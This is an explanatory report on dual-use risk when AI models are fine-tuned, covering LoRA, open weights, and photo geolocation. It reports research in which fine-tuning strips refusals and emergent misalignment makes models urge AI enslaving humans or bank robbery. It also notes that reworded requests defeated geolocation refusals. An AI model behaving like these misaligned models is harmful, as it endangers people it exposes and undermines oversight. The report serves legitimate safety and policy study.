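# Dual-use risk when general-purpose AI models are fine-tuned for narrow tasks

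## What is fine-tuning, and what makes a model dual-use?

A general-purpose AI model, or foundation model, is a program that can do many different tasks, such as summarising a text, writing code or describing a picture, because its developer trained it on very broad data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks, usually to make it better at one job. Something is dual-use if it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends or, in export law, both civilian and military ones.

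Fine-tuning and dual use are linked because the method of fine-tuning is the same whatever the purpose. The procedure that trains a general model to read X-rays can, with different examples, train it to track people or forge their voices. Governments and developers have tried to place controls on the model, the data, the act of modifying, the user and the use. Judging those controls requires some knowledge of what fine-tuning does to a model and who can do it.

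### Weights, and two rounds of training

Most current general-purpose models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. A picture or a sentence goes in as a list of numbers, each layer of the network multiplies and adds those numbers and passes the result to the next layer, and the last layer produces an answer. The numbers that the layers multiply by are the model's weights. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report on openly released models that training sets the weights and that the weights determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights and the software to run the model can use it and change it.

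During training, a model produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures how far that output is from the desired one, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. In the first round, called pre-training, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. Few organisations can afford to build a leading system from scratch. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, states that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building such a system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

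Fine-tuning starts from a trained model's weights, so it builds on everything the model learned in its expensive initial training. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies examples of the desired behaviour. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer who further trains a general model on a large set of radiological images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes someone who trains an image generator on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock.

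For text, the examples usually come in pairs, say a question in plain English and the database query that answers it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the aim of the training as

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here Φ stands for all the weights, x for the question, y for the answer and y_t for the next fragment of the answer. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make each fragment of the right answer as probable as possible, given the question and the fragments before it. The weights start at their pre-trained values Φ₀ and end at Φ₀ + ΔΦ, so ΔΦ is the only difference between the specialised model and the original. The formula is the same whatever the question-answer pairs are about.

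Reinforcement learning trains a model with a reward instead of example answers. The model makes an attempt, a person or an automatic check scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Automatic checks suit tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can verify the answer. Developers also use further training to teach models to decline certain requests, a behaviour known as refusal. Because refusals are learned through training, they depend on the same weights as the model's other behaviour, and later training can disrupt them.

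Either kind of fine-tuning can cost far less than pre-training. Bengio and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1, for about $10,000.

### Changing the prompt instead

Many changes in a model's behaviour require no training. A user can write a long instruction, paste in a few worked examples or connect the model to a search engine. A company can add filters that block certain inputs and outputs, or software that lets the model plan and act in several steps. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other components. These additions don't change the model's weights, so removing them restores its original behaviour. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so the new behaviour persists without a special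 prompt and is present in every copy of the fine-tuned model.

Training can also achieve more than a prompt. In 2021, Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, gave significantly better results than putting a few examples in its prompt. Models have since become far better at following instructions, though, so a harmful specialisation may not always need training. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) describes civilian AI that armed forces can use with little or no modification. One of its examples is the data-analysis company Palantir's battlefield assistant, which runs on publicly available language models. A rule that applied only to people who modify models would not cover a case like that.

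### LoRA: a small file that changes a large model

Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so each specialised version is a file as big as the original. In 2021 this was already a nuisance for anyone who wanted dozens of versions. Hu and colleagues at Microsoft proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called a LoRA adapter.

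The saving is easy to work out. A layer keeps its weights in a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries, about 16.8 million. LoRA leaves this table, W₀, alone and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For an adapter of rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 32,768 numbers, so there are 65,536 to train, 1/256 as many as in the original table. Multiplying B by A gives a table the same size as the original, so the two can be added.

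The adapter reduces the layer's 4,096 inputs to 8 numbers and then expands those into 4,096 outputs, so it can change the layer's output in only eight independent directions. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. Hu and colleagues guessed that so few directions would be enough because they thought adapting a trained model to a new task was a much simpler change than training it in the first place.

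Their experiments mostly support the guess. On RoBERTa large, a language model with 355 million weights, they trained 0.8 million and averaged 89.0 on a standard set of language tests, compared with 88.9 for full fine-tuning. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough, compared with a full rank of 12,288. The tasks included classifying sentences, summarising conversations and writing database queries, and they concede that harder tasks will need more trainable weights.

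Adapters take up much less space than full copies of a model, which makes them easier to store and share. With a rank of 4, and adapters on only some of the matrices, the file for a specialised GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, about the size of a handful of phone photographs. A hundred specialised versions would take 354 gigabytes (one copy of the base model plus a hundred adapters) instead of 35 terabytes. The memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. An adapter is useless without its base model, but someone who has the base can add each new skill with a quick download. The user can swap one adapter for another, or merge it permanently into the weights so that the model runs as fast as before. *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent refinement, builds on the same method.

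People can fine-tune smaller models on a home computer. Hawkins and colleagues studied image-generator adapters that imitate real people, which have spread widely. They found that training one can take as few as 20 pictures, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and about 15 minutes.

### Who holds the weights

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or another provider, and users reach it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Meta, for example, lets people download its Llama models but attaches restrictive licence conditions and withholds the training code. The difference between open-weight and open source matters less for misuse than it might seem, because the weights are what a person needs to fine-tune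 a model.

The NTIA lists three consequences of releasing a model's weights. Other people can adapt the model to purposes its developer never planned, including by training away its safeguards. The developer can no longer see or stop what users do. Users can also run the model on their own machines without sending data to anyone, which benefits hospitals and banks but also prevents anyone from monitoring how the model is used.

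Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models "come with no undo button". A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, but people who already have it can keep copying it. The French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

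This applies to widely available, capable models. More than half of commercially available foundation models in 2025 were open-weight, according to an OECD count cited in *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models are less than a year behind the best hosted ones.

Customers can also fine-tune some hosted models. The customer uploads examples through the API, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer can then use the altered model without holding its weights. The provider can inspect the uploaded examples, monitor how the customer uses the model, and close the account. None of these checks exists when someone trains an open-weight model on a private computer.

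The value of these checks is disputed. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) argues that such services bring the risk of hosted models much closer to that of open ones, because a customer can remove refusals through the API about as easily as on a downloaded copy. That comparison doesn't account for what the provider can still do afterwards, such as switching off the model if it notices the abuse.

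### Two meanings of dual-use

The older meaning of "dual-use" comes from arms control. BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, part of the US export rules, defines a dual-use item as one that has civil uses as well as terrorism, military or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, which summarises the European Union's regulation, defines dual-use items as those, including software, that people can use for both civil and military purposes.

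The newer meaning of dual-use separates beneficial uses from harmful ones, whoever the user is. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* describes a recent shift towards this meaning, as writers on the subject turned to dangers that civilians face from other civilians. This distinction doesn't match the one between civilian and military uses. A program that clones voices to rob bank customers is harmful but civilian. In *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) mention a military use that is hard to object to, a brain scanner for soldiers who may have been injured by a blast. AI had no standard definition of a dual-use capability when *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) appeared, and legal definitions of dual-use models add their own criteria.

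Taken literally, the newer meaning of dual use covers almost everything. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) give the example of the kitchen knife. Every household needs one, and nobody holds the manufacturer responsible even though kitchen knives are used in at least half of knife crimes. They suggest reserving the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. *Thorny Roses* (2023), which deals with language technology, instead limits the term to the malicious reuse of work that its makers produced without harmful intent.

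The choice between these tests affects which fine-tuned models count as dual-use. Under the intent test, a model that a criminal trains specifically for fraud is not dual-use, because its primary purpose is harm, but the general model it was built from is. Under the scale test, a tool that lets one man stalk one woman may not count, though it might if there were a million copies.

### One model, four ways to change what it is

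A gardening company could take a model that describes photographs and fine-tune it on labelled pictures of leaves so that it names plants. The same procedure, using labelled portraits instead of leaves, would produce a model that names people.

Models trained on the same pictures can have different uses if their training objectives differ. With street scenes, for example, a model trained to count pedestrians can help a city decide where to put crossings, while one trained to tell whether two pictures show the same pedestrian can be used to track someone across town.

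The other two changes are to the user and the setting, and neither alters the model. A charity could use the matching model to look for a lost child, and a violent husband could use it to look for the wife who left him. The setting could change from an airport gate, where travellers expect a camera to check their faces against a passport photograph, to a demonstration, where nobody has agreed to any check and a match may lead to an arrest.

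An inspector with the weights and training records could in principle discover the first two changes, but no inspection of the model will reveal the last two, because they don't alter it. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens point out that, for quantum technology, the label "dual-use" describes what a technology might do, while judging right and wrong requires knowing the users, the purpose and the people affected. The same applies to AI models. The moral judgement can also change when a technology changes hands, for instance when a defence company buys something that a university developed on a public science grant.

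### Marginal risk

Nearly any capable model could help someone do harm, so regulators need a way to assess a release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. When deciding what to recommend about open weights, the NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with the weights public than with the same kind of model kept behind a server. It had to exceed the risk from lesser models and from ordinary technology such as search engines. And it had to come from future releases, beyond the risk from weights already in circulation.

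Suppose a new open-weight model can work out where someone took a holiday photograph. The first condition fails if a hosted model does this equally well for anyone who asks. The second probably fails if a person with a search engine can do it in five minutes, unless the model can do it for a million photographs overnight. The third fails if a model released for download last year can already do it.

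The NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another. Bengio and colleagues also point out that small increases in risk accumulate. If each of ten successive releases makes some kind of fraud 10 per cent cheaper, each looks tolerable beside its predecessor, but by the end the fraud costs about a third of what it did at the start. The third condition makes this worse, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

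Measurement is even harder because researchers mostly study models that are already public. Their results establish the baseline but provide little information about future models. The NTIA acknowledged that the evidence to justify holding a model back might appear only after its release.

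## What does fine-tuning change in a model?

An evaluator who has both the original and fine-tuned versions of a model can give them the same tasks and compare the results to learn how its behavior changed, which nobody can see by looking at the new weights. The comparison can reveal three changes that people often confuse. The model may have gained a new skill or piece of knowledge, become more reliable at something it could already do, or stopped declining certain requests.

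Suppose a translation agency fine-tunes a model on letters in Faroese, and the new version translates a threatening letter that the old one didn't. If the old model knew no Faroese, training added an ability. If it knew Faroese but usually answered in Danish, so that only one attempt in fifty was good, a user could already have gotten the translation by trying repeatedly. If it could translate the letter but refused because of the threat, training removed the refusal. The agency sees the same improvement in all three cases, but the marginal risk differs.

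If a model fails to translate a threat written in Faroese, an evaluator can find out whether the threat was the problem by asking it to translate a Faroese recipe. A model that can translate Faroese will translate the recipe well. It takes more work to tell whether a model can't translate Faroese at all or is merely unreliable, because the evaluator has to test the model as it was before fine-tuning and let it try many times.

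### How many tries does the original model need?

Researchers call the usual measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If the old model has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding on a single try, it has a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 tries. If its chance on a single try is zero, more tries don't help.

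Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call it elicitation when training makes existing behaviour more likely, and creation when it brings new behaviour within reach. Their argument starts from a common form of reinforcement learning that also penalises the model for straying too far from the original. The ideal result of that training is

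$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here p₀ is the original model's probability of giving answer y to question x, R is the reward for that answer, β sets how closely training keeps the model to the original, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so an answer that started at zero stays at zero. If a good translation had a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a bad one 1 in 2, the good one becomes more likely than the bad one only when its factor is more than 500 times the bad one's, which requires a reward gap of more than about 6.2β.

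Real models give almost any string of words some tiny probability, so Li and Liu separate old skills from new ones by what a model could produce in practice before fine-tuning. The distinction therefore depends on the number of tries. Someone who samples the model 10,000 times will find old skills that someone who samples it ten times would call new. Li and Liu also warn against judging by the type of training, since example answers written by a stronger model can teach something new, while rewards may only strengthen what was already there.

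Experiments give mixed evidence on whether fine-tuning adds new abilities or draws out existing ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and concluded that the original models already contained all the reasoning paths of the trained ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved 23.5 per cent of them on a single random try and all 29 within 64 tries. Much of the early improvement came from the model learning to put its answer where the marking software expected it. But longer training raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent even when the marking ignored format.

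Fine-tuning can also teach a model a new skill. In a clear example from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model solved none of a family of problems in 128 tries each, but solved all of them after training in stages. The stages matter because a model that fails every time gets the same reward for every attempt, which leaves training nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way around this, in which a teacher gives hints on a few problems at the edge of the model's ability until it starts to succeed occasionally. Facts are a simpler case, because a model that has never seen a company's unpublished price list can't produce it in any number of tries but can learn it from examples.

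All these results come from tasks that the models attempted. A model that refuses every time scores zero however many tries it gets, and an evaluator could mistake its refusals for inability. OpenAI addresses this problem by using "helpful-only" models, which it has not trained to refuse, in its internal evaluations, and by running malicious fine-tuning tests.

### Losing refusals by accident

Customers who fine-tune a model can weaken its refusals without meaning to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers, then tested them on 330 requests that the companies' own rules prohibit. After training on one such collection, the share of answers with the worst harm rating rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3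 to 16.1 per cent for Llama 2. The researchers worried, for example, that a company might build a chatbot for high-school students and assume the original refusals still work. Stanford HAI recommended that developers warn their customers of this risk.

Both models are now obsolete, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones. Later researchers have seen the same effect with other kinds of harmless data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports it with maths problems and code, and treats it as a case of forgetting, in which the model loses some of its old training as it learns the new task.

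The newest research is mostly about why fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals were damaged to a similar degree whether the training examples had a lot of conflict with safety training, had little, or were chosen at random. This is evidence against the popular idea that a few unusual examples cause the damage by pulling the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety training. Fine-tuning mainly changed a model's willingness to fulfil harmful requests, more than its ability. With only 100 harmless examples, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled could rise from nearly zero to as much as 85.7 per cent, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 per cent.

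Guo and colleagues then compared, at each layer of the models, the strongest signal for starting the answer with a refusal and the strongest signal for starting it with compliance. In the original model, the refusal signal was stronger in the layers near the end. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher. When they copied internal activity from one model into the other, the last layer had the most influence on which signal was stronger. A fixed refusal-style opening halved the rate of harmful answers without retraining, and a few safety examples restored the refusals. So the model still carried the information that a request was harmful, but training had broken the link between that information and the answer. Training with LoRA adapters reduced the damage, but less so as the amount of data grew.

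Stanford HAI concluded from the 2023 experiments that fine-tuning adds no new undesirable behaviour and only uncovers what safety training had hidden. This could explain why a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers when asked for them, but it less easily explains why some models give harmful answers to people who did not ask for them.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers call a model misaligned when its behaviour goes against what its developers and users want. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated tasks. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. The example answers in the training data contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about.

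Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the published study, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as one would expect. The model also gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. In some of these answers it proposed that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave violent advice.

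Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, and they did so in every field. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than ridiculous ones. The effect also appeared when the team used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. It appeared in models without safety training too, so it can't be just a loss of refusals.

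Fine-tuning can cause misalignment without a large model or a large change. Wang and colleagues describe work by another group in which models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time and coherent answers 99 per cent of the time. That group produced the effect with the smallest possible LoRA adapter, a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix.

Wang and colleagues found this misalignment easy to reverse. After training on 120 examples of secure code, the model that had learned to write insecure code scored 0.1 per cent on their misalignment test. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also saw rapid recovery when they retrained a model on good financial advice. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they made the lengths similar, most of the apparent recovery disappeared.

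A fine-tuned model can do well on standard tests and still be misaligned on prompts that resemble its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful chat. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 22.3 per cent of the time when the prompt told it to write its answer as Python code. In another experiment, they trained a model on normal recipes mixed with fish recipes that contained poison. It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Even training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the insecure code did not remove the problem for prompts that resembled code.

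The broadest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They left out test items from the same field as the training data, and for 12 of the datasets they also trained a control on the same questions with good answers. Their score for each behaviour is

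$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A rise from 60 to 80 per cent gives 0.5, because it covers half of the remaining distance to 100.

Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size, and the controls stayed near zero. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. Qwen3.8's unusual design meant the adapters reached fewer of its important parts, which may explain why it changed so little. Advice on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons changed least of all the behaviours, with a highest score of 0.176.

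### Why does it spread?

Wang and colleagues think that a model learns many characters, or personas, from its pre-training text, including villains and sarcastic advisers. Such a character might write bad medical advice, so training can fit examples of that advice by strengthening the character, which also brings out its other habits.

Their evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that split GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million components, each active on particular kinds of text. The component with the strongest effect on misalignment responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar components in four open-weight models and traced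 them to web pages about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, disagree with the persona account. They measured how close each test question was to the training examples inside the model before any harmful training. The closer the question, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and data. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. Models that were simply told to act evil showed no such pattern.

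This is strong evidence against a single switch from good to evil, but weaker evidence against personas in general, because Wang and colleagues found ten relevant components and saw different bad habits after different training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the training method also matters. In Qwen2.5 models, LoRA moved internal activity towards the misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning moved it away. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses another account that doesn't involve a persona, in which the fine-tuned model follows instructions more readily and reads hostile intent into them.

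Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on different models, data and training set-ups, so nobody has yet tested them against one another. The measurements are also unreliable, because most studies use another language model as the judge, and it can score mistakes as malice. In an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model fine-tuned on a dataset of faces described an unrelated picture as a skydiving scene and received a misalignment score of 95. That description looks more like a mistake than malice. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of this research needs stronger evidence before it can guide decisions about deployment or regulation.

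### An experiment on privacy and autonomy

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of AI prompted a small experiment in 2026. It was meant to explore whether training a model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons might cause emergent misalignment, and was presented as just a proof of concept.

Researchers generated three datasets, each with 3,000 questions and bad answers. The answers in one showed mild disregard for privacy, those in another showed strong disregard, and those in the third encouraged autonomous action when the risks and rewards were unclear. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion weights on each dataset and then asked open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored the answers. An answer counted as emergently misaligned only if it was coherent, badly aligned and unrelated to the training topic. If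 a model trained to disregard privacy said it would track every human, that answer would not count.

| Model | Emergently misaligned answers | Average alignment score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25% | 74.1 |
| Mild disregard for privacy | 0.25% | 79.0 |
| Strong disregard for privacy | 11.25% | 55.0 |
| Autonomous action | 0.00% | 74.3 |

The paper describes the strong privacy result as expected and the lack of effect from the other two datasets as slightly surprising. It interprets the outcome as a sign that fine-tuning for mass surveillance could cause emergent misalignment. The data only weakly support this, because they included bad advice, such as not turning on two-factor authentication, and training a model to match faces in camera footage involves nothing similar. The zero for autonomous action is no more conclusive, because the test covered autonomy in general, not weapons,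 and used one small model.

### What the training label leaves out

A model's training task is a fair guide to what it has practised, since a model trained on insecure code does write insecure code, but a poor guide to what it will refuse after fine-tuning or how it will answer questions outside its speciality. Classifying these models by training task would put the two privacy models under the same heading, although one gave 45 times as many misaligned answers as the other. It would also make the models that Qi and colleagues trained on everyday instructions look harmless.

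Classification therefore requires tests, both before and after training, of how the model handles the task itself, requests it should decline, and unrelated questions. The original model should get many tries at the task. But these tests may miss problems in practice. Dubiński and colleagues' model misbehaved when a prompt resembled its training data, and an inspector who has never seen that data would have little reason to try such a prompt, such as a question about a fishing trip.

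## How does an image or language model become a surveillance tool?

Surveillance is the collection of information about people, such as where they are or what they are saying, usually to monitor or control them. Much of it consists of tasks that general-purpose models do every day, like describing a picture or summarising a text. A well-documented example is working out where someone took a photograph, which journalists do to check pictures from war zones and a stalker could do to find someone's home.

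In *PIGEON*, Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University adapted CLIP, OpenAI's general image-and-text model, to guess where a photograph was taken. They tested the system on GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a street somewhere in the world and guess its location on a map.

### How PIGEON works

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions. CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption belong together, and different when they don't. The model can then match words to pictures, but it can't output a latitude and longitude.

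Earlier researchers had found it hard to train a model to predict coordinates directly, so Haas and colleagues divided the world into cells and had the model choose among them. They started from administrative districts, because things like road markings and street signs often change at a border. They merged neighbouring districts within the same country until each cell had enough training photos. They split districts that had many photos around the places where those photos clustered.

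Next, the researchers continued CLIP's training on captions generated from data about each location. Captions might name the region and country, describe the climate ("This location has a temperate oceanic climate"), or state which side of the road people drive on. Some gave the month, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat snow as a sign of the far north.

They then added an output layer, which turns CLIP's numbers for a picture into a probability for each cell. Ordinary training would count a guess in the next town and a guess on another continent as equally wrong. Their loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, takes distance into account:

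$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i w_i \log p_i, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{d_i - d_{\text{true}}}{75\text{ km}}\right)$$

Here p_i is the probability that the model gives to cell i, d_i is the distance from the photo's real location to the centre of that cell, and d_true is the same distance for the correct cell. The correct cell has a weight of 1. A cell whose centre is 75 km further away has a weight of 0.37, and at 750 km further the weight is practically zero. The model therefore gets some credit for choosing a cell close to the correct one.

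In the last step, the system takes the five most probable cells, finds the training photos in them that most resemble the new one, and returns the coordinates of the best match.

### What each step added

Haas and colleagues trained PIGEON to work out where Street View images were taken, using 100,000 places from GeoGuessr with four images of each, facing in different directions. On 5,000 other places, it named the right country 92 per cent of the time. It guessed within 25 km for 40.4 per cent of them, but within 1 km for only 5.4 per cent. In 458 GeoGuessr matches against people who didn't know they were playing a machine, it ranked among the top 0.01 per cent of players. It also won all six games against one of the world's best professional players.

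The team removed the components one after another to find out what each contributed. The table lists the results in reverse order, from the simplest version to the full system.

| Version | Within 25 km | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP with a trained output layer, one photo | 24.1% | 148.0 km |
| + loss based on distance | 24.2% | 131.1 km |
| + four photos of each place | 32.5% | 60.8 km |
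| + fine-tuning of CLIP's last layer | 32.7% | 61.8 km |
| + extra prediction tasks, such as climate | 33.2% | 60.6 km |
| + cells based on administrative borders | 34.5% | 55.5 km |
| + training on captions | 35.0% | 50.0 km |
| + lookup of similar training photos | 39.9% | 45.5 km |
| + freezing CLIP's last layer again (full PIGEON) | 40.4% | 44.4 km |

Giving the system four photos instead of one produced the biggest gain in accuracy within 25 km, 8.3 percentage points. The lookup added 4.9 points. Changing CLIP's own weights added much less on this measure, 0.2 points from fine-tuning the last layer and 0.4 from training on captions. These numbers depend somewhat on the order of the steps, and the caption training may also have improved the lookup. Even so, CLIP had already learned many of the visual differences between places in its general training, and the new output layer mostly had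 to learn which differences belonged to which cell.

This is a problem for any rule that depends on how much a developer changes a model, because the simplest version changes none of CLIP's weights and still places a quarter of its guesses within 25 km of the correct location.

### What the researchers held back

Haas and colleagues discussed misuse at unusual length for their field. They listed benefits for navigation, geography teaching and journalism, but warned of privacy risks and said any military version deserved particular scrutiny, since US military grants had funded recent work by others. They called the technology dual-use, withheld the weights and released the code "for academic validation". They noted that neither their system nor any other could reliably find the right street.

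Withholding the weights made PIGEON harder, but not impossible, to copy, because CLIP was already available to download and the paper explains the method. Someone who wanted a copy still had to collect the photos and run the training, which would stop most jealous ex-partners but not an intelligence service. Even that obstacle has shrunk, because *GeoLocSFT* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune a newer general model for the same task with little data and computing. It criticises systems such as PIGEON for needing enormous amounts of both.

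### General models can now do it untrained

Many people no longer need a specialised model to locate a photograph, because vision-language models, which accept pictures and answer in text, can do it without extra training. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 of them. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, placed 61 per cent of photos that resembled social-media posts within 1 km of their true location. About 85 per cent of the photos in that collection contained some text, which helps a lot. On street views from around the world, GPT-4.1 placed only 11.6 per cent within 100 km.

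Another of their tests allows a direct comparison with a specialised model, PIGEOTTO. Haas and colleagues built it as a version of PIGEON for single photos and trained it on about 4.5 million images from Flickr and Wikipedia. On a standard set of 3,000 Flickr photos, PIGEOTTO placed 11.3 per cent within 1 km of their true location and GPT-4.1 placed 19.1 per cent. Special training probably still helped in 2025 with scenes that lack obvious clues, such as empty roads. PIGEON did far better than GPT-4.1 on street views, although it saw four pictures of each place and the test sets were different.

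Photos of homes are more worrying. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 pictures in California, including staged selfies and views of private houses, and asked models "Where is it?" Most of the models did better than 268 non-experts recruited online. Given three guesses, GPT-5 came within 564 metres for 22 per cent of the pictures. California law treats location data that precise as sensitive personal information. Pictures of homes were, however, harder to place than selfies taken in public.

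Accuracy also varies with the model and the region. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a different test, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56 per cent and the best open-weight model 35 per cent. Models scored up to 42.7 per cent higher in some parts of the world than in others.

The newest results are from October 2026. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 525 ordinary outdoor photos from six world regions, excluding famous landmarks. When they asked GPT-5-mini where the photos were taken, it placed 39 per cent within 25 km of the true location and 7.6 per cent within 1 km. They then told it to list the clues first and narrow the location from country to street, using web searches. This raised the figures to 48 and 17 per cent. With the same instructions, Gemini-3-Flash reached 58 and 26 per cent. Both are cheap models, and the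 whole procedure cost less than 20 cents a photo, so the strongest models can probably do better. In *GeoCloak*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini-3.1-Pro, also without special instructions, named the correct city 51 per cent of the time.

In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the model identified a street in Austin, Texas, from the names of three shops. Each chain has branches in many cities, but few places have all three together. Signs appeared among the clues for 69 per cent of the photos that Gemini-3-Flash placed within 1 km. For rougher guesses, the model relied more on plants, climate and terrain.

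The ability to locate a photo seems to come from the captions in general training data. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that tried to predict a photo's location from the internal activity of various models. On average, this worked better with a small version of CLIP than with a much larger model trained only on images. Captions often mention places, so training a model to describe pictures also teaches it some geography, whether or not the developer intends it.

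### Refusals and altered photos

Model providers can train their models to refuse requests for a location, or check the answers before users see them. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that rewording the request could get past such refusals every time. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker can also switch to a model without these safeguards.

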